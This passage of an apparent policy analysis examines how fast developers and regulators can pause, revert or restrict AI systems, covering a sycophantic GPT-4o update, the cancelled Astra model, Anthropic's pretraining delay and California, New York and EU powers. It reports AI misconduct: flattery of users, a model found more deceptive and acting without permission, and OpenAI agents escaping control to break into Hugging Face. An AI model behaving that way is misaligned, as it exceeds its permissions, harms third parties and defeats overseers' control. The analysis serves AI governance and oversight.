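OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows how long it can take to revert a deployed model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI described the sequence of events in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Over the next two days it monitored how people used the model and how they reacted to it. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

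The episode lasted about five days, and restoring the old version took one of them. OpenAI switched back gradually because a sudden change across so many computers could have caused new faults. It could act this quickly because it still had the old version and the machines to run it. A business that had built its own product around the new version would have needed more time to adjust.

The lag looks longer if we count from the first sign of trouble. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company could have prevented the problem by postponing the release, but it went ahead because its other tests and a trial with users had gone well. It later called this the wrong decision. Restoring the old model also could not undo the advice people had already received, so some of the harm may have continued after the withdrawal.

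In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, calls this a rare step for a major developer. Cancelling a release needs no phase-out, because no customers depend on the model yet, but the developer can still use it internally.

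### Ending internal use

A developer can block its staff and software from using a model by withdrawing their access. This could take minutes for one system and days for a large organisation with many copies and automated jobs. *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (Li, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI concluded from the previous few days' tests that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model, and restricted internal work on it.

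Even then, OpenAI kept testing Astra internally and paused only the work that did not meet stricter security requirements. A developer needs to know what a model can do before deciding how to protect it. But each remaining use requires its own safeguards, and somebody has to check that staff have not overlooked a copy of the model.

Developers also find internal use harder to give up as they rely on it for research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). If these findings are right, a company that stopped using its best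 models internally would lose much of its recent gain in speed.

### How long the Hugging Face incident went on

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Willison (2026) compiled the dates of the incident in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, using a talk that OpenAI gave in August. The dates show how long the first step of a halt can take.

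The agents' unauthorised activity inside OpenAI began on 8 May. OpenAI first tried to contain it 57 days later, on 4 July, but did not end it. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Detailed Timeline of OpenAI's Cyberattack on Hugging Face* (2026) puts a further phase between 8 and 19 July. If those dates are correct, the activity lasted about 72 days. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in when it contacted the company after an internal investigation. It disclosed its role on 21 July, the week after Hugging Face reported the incident, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

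Stopping computers faster would have made little difference during those first 57 days. In September, by contrast, OpenAI received an alarm within 15 minutes. The company had expanded its monitoring by then, which probably helped, but the September incident was also less severe. One quick alarm does not show how many other problems the monitoring would miss.

The difference between 4 and 19 July also matters because a developer may believe it has completed a halt when it has dealt with only part of the problem. In the rule for the shortest useful warning, L ≥ R + T/2 + S, the lag runs until the driver has actually stopped growing, so it includes the time spent on a failed first attempt.

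### Protecting weights before somebody steals them

Improving security takes much longer than pausing a training run. A developer can remove some employees' access to the weights in a day, but it may have to replace equipment, separate networks, redesign software and find out which employees or suppliers pose a risk. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. It concludes that protecting weights against these states will require much more investment over several years.

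Building a security programme is more like building Lake Washington's sewers than shutting a pipe. But each new sewer kept some phosphorus out of the lake, while a half-finished security programme may give little protection against a skilled thief, who needs only one way in. The rule's average of T/2 is then too short, and the requirement is closer to R + T, as it is when all the cuts come at the end of a phase-out.

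Suppose a company needs 3 months to approve a security programme and 24 months to complete it. If the protection improved evenly, the rule would require 15 months of warning. If the weights remain vulnerable until the last part is in place, the company needs 27 months. It can avoid needing such early warning by postponing the model until the security is ready, because its own weights then don't become more dangerous to lose during the work.

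A developer that deliberately releases a model's weights can't recall them. It can remove its own download page, ask other sites to remove theirs and change the licence, but it can't erase every private copy or make people install a safer version. But customers who use a model through the developer's servers lose access when the developer switches it off.

Restricting who receives the weights may not prevent their spread. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted a copy for anyone to download (Vincent, 2023, *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*, The Verge). Theft has the same consequence as release, except that the developer may not know it has happened.

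The table brings these actions together. The times are rough, and apply after the decision, so they leave out most of R.

| Action | Time to carry it out | What can make it slower | Similar case in an ecosystem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a training run | Minutes to hours | A failed stopping mechanism | Shutting an industrial pipe |
| Revert a deployed model | About a day for GPT-4o | Keeping a large service stable | Lowering a catch limit |
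| End internal use | Minutes to days | Many copies and automated jobs | Closing a fishery with many boats |
| Protect weights from theft | Weeks for some measures, years for the strongest | New equipment and research | Building sewers |
| Recall released weights | Impossible to guarantee | Private copies | Recovering phosphorus already spread over farmland |

The phosphorus stored in soil declines very slowly once farmers stop adding to it, but the supply of released weights need not decline at all, because people can copy them as often as they like. Old models may become less dangerous as defences improve, but the developer cannot control how soon that happens.

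### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the Claude developer Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if safety progress was still unsatisfactory in January.

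Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that, besides the delay, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to other tasks, including alignment. This is a larger intervention than leaving some computers idle because it slows one kind of work and speeds up another, somewhat as if a fishing fleet stayed in port and its crews spent the time restoring habitat. Customers kept their access to existing Claude models.

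The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 percent of the delay. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

The small figure makes more sense given that Anthropic postponed only one stage of one model and continued its other research and development. Its staff can still test ideas on smaller models, improve existing models and prepare the next run, which may go better as a result. Some of the lost time may already have been recovered by the time pretraining starts.

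Anthropic also committed, as an experiment, to waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect. If the wait applied throughout the period in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development, he estimates that it would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposed for legislation, would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months.

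A 14-day wait can achieve more than a 42-day delay because it recurs with each new model and applies to internal use, where AI helps to build its successors. The estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and the longest ones assume that developers apply the wait to every small improvement. They are better evidence of which measure achieves more than of any exact number of days.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a company could give up six weeks, or half of a three-month lead, without making dangerous capabilities arrive much later.

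### Why stopping one run may not stop the driver

Whether a halt stops the driver depends on the danger. If one company's agents are misbehaving in one run, ending that run removes the immediate danger whatever its rivals do. But if the danger comes from increasingly capable AI anywhere in the world, the driver is the whole industry's progress. One company's pause then removes only a small part of the driver, as when one of hundreds of farms around a lake stops using fertiliser.

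A simple calculation gives the most that a pause by the leading developer could achieve. Suppose it stops completely for D months, its nearest rival is G months behind, and the rival continues at the same speed. The best available AI then arrives later by no more than the smaller of the two:

**delay ≤ min(D, G)**

If a company is three months ahead of its rival and pauses for six months, it delays the frontier by three months, because the rival catches up halfway through the pause and then moves ahead. If the two companies are level, the pause does not delay the frontier. The delay is also smaller if the leader continues its research, as Anthropic has.

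A joint pause would delay the frontier more than a pause by one developer. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If every leading American developer stopped for two years and Chinese developers kept their pace, the frontier would be delayed by at most about a year. The formula is only a starting point, because followers might slow down if they learn partly from the leaders' models, or speed up if investors and researchers moved to them.

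Faster progress leaves developers less time to stop a training run or withdraw a model. If METR's estimate for Anthropic applied to the whole industry, progress that would have taken 12 months at the previous year's pace would take about 6.

Lifland and Amodei draw different conclusions from the race. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because AI will bring great benefits. Amodei wants to slow development enough to make it safe, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible. Lifland thinks that reaching very low risk requires slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research and development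 as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious.

The disagreement is largely about how long the safety work will take. If it takes a year, American developers' existing lead might give them most of the time they need, but no unilateral pause can provide enough time for work that takes a decade.

### Commercial pressure and the companies' replies

Pausing is technically easy, but a developer that pauses may lose customers, staff and investment to a rival that keeps going. These losses would come immediately, while the benefit is uncertain and partly goes to others. Fishers who accept a smaller catch face the same difficulty when other boats take the fish they leave behind.

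In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of the two essays, Amodei (2026) warns that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks more acute. The second essay replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that good practices at one company can spread when job candidates and customers ask other companies for them.

Critics doubt that AI companies should judge their own pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests but argues that at other times it does not. On this view, a company that stays in front to set a good example also pushes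 its rivals to go faster.

Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a pause is a sacrifice or merely convenient for the developer. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use its computers for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably speak out if the pause were a pretence. A third pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, such as moving researchers to safety work. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have punished the company. However, a single day's price can move for many reasons.

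OpenAI has likewise presented its pauses as safety measures. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in August 2026 that the whole field would have to coordinate on shared standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". The company's decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for the following weeks, is some evidence for this. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement in which OpenAI also accepted that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. A company loses less by pausing if its rivals must pause too, so its leaders can sincerely want a common rule while continuing to compete without one.

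## How quickly could a regulator halt an AI system?

A regulator can seldom stop an AI system as fast as its developer can, because the developer controls the machines and usually learns of a problem first. The regulator has to learn of the problem, obtain evidence, establish that the law lets it act, order a halt and make the developer obey. The steps up to the order count toward the decision delay, R, and enforcement counts toward the phase-out time, T. If the developer challenges the order in court, a judge may suspend it while the case continues, which would lengthen the lag further.

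How quickly a regulator can halt an AI system depends largely on how many of the necessary steps it completed before the problem arose. For example, in November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways six days after an incident. The state also sued OpenAI that month over the July break-in at Hugging Face, but that took about four months, and the filing did not stop anything by itself.

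### Six days to restrict Waymo

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said that the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

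The interval is much longer if we count from the first sign of trouble. The DMV said similar incidents had occurred on 18 May, 177 days before the order. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had already paused its freeway rides in the state once that year. The department could act within days of judging the hazard imminent, but it made that judgment only after the problem had recurred.

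### What the permit changed

Companies need a permit to put driverless cars into service in California. Under the rules in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, most applicants must first complete 50,000 miles of autonomous test driving. They must also submit a safety case, a description of the evidence that their vehicles are safe. The DMV therefore has information about the cars and authority over them before anything goes wrong.

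The DMV also keeps receiving evidence. A police officer who sees an apparent traffic violation can issue a notice, which the company must send to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer asks for a priority review. The DMV can also question the company itself, and it can shorten the deadline for a response when it suspects an imminent hazard. A company that fails to respond can lose its permit.

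The DMV must normally give 30 days' written notice before it restricts a permit, but it can skip the notice if it finds an imminent hazard. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. In a lawsuit, by contrast, the state usually has to win at least a preliminary argument before a judge orders the defendant to stop.

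The permit also made a partial halt possible. The DMV can limit the number of cars, the hours, the area or the type of road, or require a human driver in the car. Waymo's cars kept operating on ordinary California streets, while the company itself suspended freeway rides in its other markets. The freeway ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, so the company has a strong reason to produce evidence quickly.

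California has arranged an even faster response for some emergencies. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes how emergency officials can send a company an electronic request to direct its cars out of an area within two minutes. Officials can expect this speed only because the state decided beforehand who may send a request and how a company must respond.

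### Four months to sue OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. California sued on 16 November, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports. The subpoena came 71 days after the disclosure and the lawsuit 47 days later, for a total of 118 days.

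OpenAI had no permit that the state could restrict. In its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of breaking California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and of creating a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. The state asks a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, pay $2,500 for each violation and give up any resulting profits.

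| Step | Waymo | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the problem | Incidents on public roads, 5 and 6 November | Company's disclosure, 21 July |
| Obtain evidence | Permit holder must answer questions | Subpoena, 30 September |
| Establish authority | Permit rules on imminent hazards | State must persuade a judge |
| Order a halt | 11 November | No order when the state sued on 16 November |
| Hear the company's objections | After the restriction begins | Normally before any order |

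Evidence was also harder to get, because passers-by can film a car on a freeway but can't see what an agent does inside a company's computers. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

The parties disagree about how much warning OpenAI had. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards it had produced since July.

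The two cases also differed in urgency, so they are an imperfect comparison of permits and lawsuits. Waymo's cars were still driving on freeways when the DMV acted, whereas the break-in was over and OpenAI had already paused some training, so the attorney general could take time to build a case about past conduct. In an emergency, the state could ask a judge for a temporary order, possibly within days, but it would still need evidence and a legal ground. Finding a legal ground may be especially hard before any harm has occurred. The lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubt that people can sue to stop an AI disaster in advance.

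### Reporting deadlines and halting powers

Three recent laws on the most capable AI models require developers to report serious incidents, which shortens the first step of a halt. The later steps involve the power to stop a model. Of the three laws, only the European Union's expressly allows a regulator to have a model withdrawn because of the danger it poses.

| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | What authorities can do | Position in December 2026 |
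|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | Request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model; fine it | Enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Use the Act's powers | Voluntary; most major developers have signed |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Seek fines of up to $1 million per violation | In force |
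| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | Seek fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers of general-purpose models can meet their obligations under the Act. It gives signatories two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 to report a death, and 15 to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

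The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places its strictest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that promised to pause at a certain danger level could be fined if it didn't. In the last section's example, 100,000 idle processors cost $4.8 million a day. The maximum fine for one violation would equal about five hours of that idle time, so a large developer might well find it cheaper to pay the fine than to pause.

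An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to build in a way to shut their models down and to report incidents within 72 hours. The governor vetoed it over fears for the state's competitiveness, and SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

New York's governor first signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles Waymo's permit, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the company does not have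 to show that its model is safe. The requirement therefore lets the state act against a company that has not filed, but gives it no ground for stopping a dangerous model whose developer has filed.

New York is still assembling the staff to enforce its RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November. A separate state office has opened registration, which developers must complete by 1 January.

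Congress could also weaken both states' laws, and state officials might then lose authority they had spent years preparing to use. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal from June 2026 that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development.

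### When the reporting clock starts

Under a 72-hour deadline, the regulator may hear of a problem more than 72 hours after it starts, because the deadline runs from when the developer learns of it. In California, the reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident. In New York, it begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so.

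The July break-in shows how much time can pass before an incident is discovered. If 4 July, when OpenAI first tried to contain its agents, counts as the date of discovery, New York's deadline would have expired on 7 July and California's on 19 July. Those 12 days would matter in an emergency, but by 4 July the agents' unauthorised activity had already gone on for 57 days.

The states might not have received a report, because both laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, which is far below that threshold.

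The remaining category might have applied to the July case, though a lawyer could argue either side. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The EU code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches seems a closer fit, although OpenAI might have argued that it did not apply to experimental models.

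California and New York also require large developers to send officials summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Officials could therefore learn of a danger before an incident, but a finding made just after one summary might not reach them for almost three months.

### How long a European order might take

The EU's powers over general-purpose models belong to the European Commission, which acts through its AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three of these powers: the office can demand documents, evaluate a model with the help of independent experts, and require the provider to take measures. Providers that disobey face fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300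 million, far more than either state law allows for one violation.

The EU amended the Act in mid-2026 and postponed several other deadlines. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026) reports that one group of rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and another from August 2027 to August 2028. But the start date for enforcement against general-purpose models did not change, and the AI Office gained wider supervisory powers.

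The European Commission's *Article 93*, which gives the AI Act's text as of 27 July 2026, allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, who can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The article requires an evaluation before the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk, but not before it requests a withdrawal. The Commission could therefore act quickly under this text, although a provider might challenge a withdrawal made without evidence from an evaluation.

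The Act's recitals (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) also give providers the procedural rights set out in an earlier EU regulation on product safety checks. That regulation normally gives a company at least 10 working days to be heard before an authority acts, except in urgent cases.

Suppose a provider reports an incident 5 days after learning of it, the office needs 14 days to obtain documents and 42 to evaluate the model, and the provider then has 14 days to be heard. The times for documents and evaluation are invented, since the Act sets no deadline for either. On these figures, the order comes 75 days after the provider learned of the incident. If the office treats the case as urgent and omits the evaluation and the advance hearing, the order could come after 19 days, which is still more than three times as long as the DMV's order against Waymo took.

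Europe's experience regulating large online platforms suggests that the slower version is more likely at first. The Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year, according to Christoph. The AI Office also has fewer staff than the team that handled those cases. A report that Christoph cites recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

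The power to withdraw a model may also come too late for some dangers. Restriction, withdrawal and recall apply only once a provider makes a model available on the market, so they do not cover a training run or a model that only the developer's staff use. The Commission might address these cases by demanding measures to reduce a systemic risk, but the Act does not mention an order to stop training.

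### Preparing for an emergency

Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that, after the Hugging Face break-in, members of both parties in the US Congress proposed a bill letting the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm". State officials lack this authority. The bill would remove one cause of delay, but officials would still have to recognise the danger, identify the machines involved and reach somebody able to switch them off.

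*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines the US government's ability to detect and respond to three kinds of emergency: a powerful AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, or users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. It recommends preparing for these as officials prepare for terrorism and pandemics, where nobody knows exactly what will happen or when.

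Some preparation costs little money. New York will require each large developer to name a main contact and two substitutes who can answer the state's inquiries. If finding the right person at a company takes a day and stopping the computation takes an hour, a current list of telephone numbers would save more time than better equipment for stopping it. Regular drills would show whether the people on the list answer at night and have the authority to act.

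A national order applies only to the companies and machines under that country's jurisdiction. If the danger comes from AI progress worldwide, several governments would have to halt together, and each would want proof that the others had complied. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the computing power used in training and check compliance by tracking AI chips and how their owners use them. Scher and colleagues think this would work technically if governments adopted it now, but acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

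Most of the lag in such a halt would come before anyone switched off a machine, while governments negotiated the terms, counted their chips and admitted inspectors. In Hocherman and colleagues' review of environmental problems, the fastest global response, to protect the ozone layer, took 13 years from the first scientific publication. An AI agreement could be quicker because relatively few companies operate the largest data centres, but ruling out secret facilities would be harder than checking that known ones had been switched off.

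According to Christoph, the EU is already working through an international network with several governments, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, on common ways to test AI models. Shared methods could shorten the argument over evidence, but they do not provide a way to check that another country has stopped.

### The case against fast halting powers

Officials who act within hours will sometimes halt a system unnecessarily. Early evidence about an AI incident is usually incomplete, and as with the lakes and fisheries, warnings of rare events can be false more often than not. A company may permanently lose customers during an unnecessary halt, and officials may find it harder to order the next one.

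A government could also abuse the power, for example by shutting down a model to punish its developer for criticism, help a favoured competitor or suppress information before an election. The features that made the Waymo order fast, such as action before a hearing, would also let an abusive order take effect before anybody could challenge it.

Some of the harm from a halt falls on users. A hospital or bank that relies on a model may have no replacement ready, and companies that use it to defend their networks would lose that protection while attackers kept their own tools. If an older version is available, as it was for GPT-4o, switching to it suddenly can still cause new faults. Even a freeway ban may reduce safety if some passengers switch to more dangerous cars.

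These objections are weaker for short or partial halts. Suppose stopping a model costs 1 unit a day, a disaster would cost 1,000 units, and a halt would prevent it 80 percent of the time. By the rule p > C/(eB) from the section on remedies, a three-day halt is worthwhile if the probability of disaster exceeds about 0.4 percent. For a 26-day halt, the longest a company might wait for a hearing under the DMV's emergency rules, the threshold is about 3 percent.

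A law could let officials stop a model for a few days on weak evidence and require a judge's approval for anything longer. Officials would need to be able to learn something useful in those few days, or they would face the same decision again with users already cut off. This approach would work better for a model that runs on the developer's servers than for one whose weights have been released, because the developer cannot recall those weights no matter how quickly the order arrives.

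## How much warning can AI indicators give, and is it enough?

A developer can stop a training run within hours, while a regulator may need days or months to order a halt. Whether either is fast enough depends on how early someone detects the danger. Developers look for it mainly with capability tests, which measure what a model can do, and with forecasts, which use past results to predict what larger models will be able to do. Forecasts could give weeks or months of warning in good conditions, but in the clearest real case so far, the developer recognised a dangerous ability only in a model it had already built.

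### What AI developers measure

To test a model's capabilities, an AI developer first chooses a threshold, such as the ability to break into well-protected computers without human help, and then tests how close the model has come to it. These tests have little in common with the variance and autocorrelation that ecologists calculate for lakes, which can rise even if nobody knows where the threshold is.

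OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two kinds of test. Automated tests produce a score, and the company decides in advance which score suggests that a model may have reached a threshold. Experts can then look more closely, for example by running laboratory studies on biological risks.

AI companies set their own thresholds, whereas a lake's threshold is a property of the lake. A model just above a company's threshold may be only slightly more dangerous than one just below it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called its first risk levels speculative. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records two revisions in 2026 to the threshold for automated AI research, which the company says "has proven difficult to operationalize".

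If danger rises gradually, a late warning allows some extra harm but still leaves a chance to act. A sharper threshold is plausible for AI that speeds up its own development, because each improvement would help produce the next. The calculations below assume a sharp threshold because lead time is counted back from a specific date.

Some AI indicators are slow because, like the lake statistics, they need a long record. One of OpenAI's two signs of fully automated AI research is that a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, or about four weeks, for several months in a row. If "several" means three, about three generations would arrive before anyone could confirm the change. OpenAI's other sign, an AI agent that does research better than people, could come earlier. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the rate of AI progress, whether the company has observed it or only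 expects it.

### Test intervals and safety buffers

A test covers only the model tested, so the developer has to repeat it as training continues. The first safety policies set the interval between tests in effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Some also set a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning while a model was still well below the dangerous level.

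| Developer | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every 4-fold rise in effective compute or 3 months; 6-fold buffer (2023) | Public risk report every 3–6 months; no fixed compute interval or buffer (2026) |
| OpenAI | Every 2-fold rise, including during training; forecasts to provide lead time (2023) | Before each major deployment; during development if forecasts justify it (2025) |
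| Google DeepMind | Every 6-fold rise and every 3 months of fine-tuning; "adequate" buffer (2024) | Regular tests with an alert level; no stated interval (2025) |

The interval and the buffer together determine the warning. Suppose a developer tests whenever compute has grown by a factor i, and the alarm sounds at any test where the model has at least 1/k of the compute that would take it to the threshold. In the worst case, one test falls just short of the alarm level, and the next comes at i/k of the threshold compute. The share of the compute still to come is then

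1 − i/k

Anthropic's original figures were a test interval of i = 4 and a buffer of k = 6, so at least a third of the compute needed to reach the threshold remains when the alarm sounds. If a run uses compute at a constant rate and would reach the threshold on day 100, the alarm sounds by day 67. If i is larger than k, the model can cross the threshold between tests without an alarm. Google DeepMind's sixfold interval would therefore have needed a buffer of more than sixfold. The company promised early warning tests with an adequate buffer but gave no number.

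Even frequent tests can leave long gaps near the end of a run. Testing at every doubling puts tests on days 12.5, 25, 50 and 100 of a 100-day run, so the last gap is 50 days. With a fourfold interval, it is 75 days.

Anthropic found its own rules hard to follow. In a review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Some tests also left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In October 2024 it extended the three-month interval to six months because frequent deadlines had left its teams less time for thorough testing. It dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of testing could not support a precise figure.

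The 2026 policy replaced fixed intervals with public risk reports. Each may describe Anthropic as it was up to 30 days before publication, so the latest report could be about seven months out of date just before the next one appears. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. These are deadlines for publication, and the company may test more often.

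OpenAI loosened its schedule too. In 2023 it planned monthly risk reports to its leaders and a safety drill at least once a year. In the 2025 version, it gave the drills lower priority than continuous testing of safeguards, explaining that more frequent releases require automated tests. Google DeepMind (2025) describes applying safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "tracked capability levels" in certain domains.

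The companies had a fair reason to move away from compute, because a model can gain abilities from better prompts, better tools or training after the main run, none of which needs much extra computation. But without a stated interval and buffer, outsiders can no longer calculate how much warning a policy is meant to provide.

### The warning about Astra

OpenAI's 2023 framework included a hypothetical case in which staff discover a better prompting technique and forecast that a model will reach Critical, the highest risk level, in cybersecurity within six months. This gives the company time to prepare before training continues. A real model reached that level in 2026, but the warning came much later than in the hypothetical case.

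The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026 it decided that Astra, which it was preparing for release, might already be Critical. Eleven days later OpenAI still described the update as future work. By then it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, its largest planned run was on hold, and many Astra jobs were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems.

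On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, 25 days after it first raised the possibility. The lead time before that threshold was at best zero, because the tests detected an ability the model already had. OpenAI could still respond because it controlled the weights and the public did not yet have access. It reports that it strengthened its protections before releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra. There is less room to respond if a model can cause harm from inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July.

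A precautionary rule gained OpenAI some time. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. If it had waited for firmer evidence about Astra, the strictest safeguards might have started 25 days later. OpenAI also had more notice in biology, where it says it described stronger safeguards in June 2025, while its models were still approaching High, the lower of its two thresholds.

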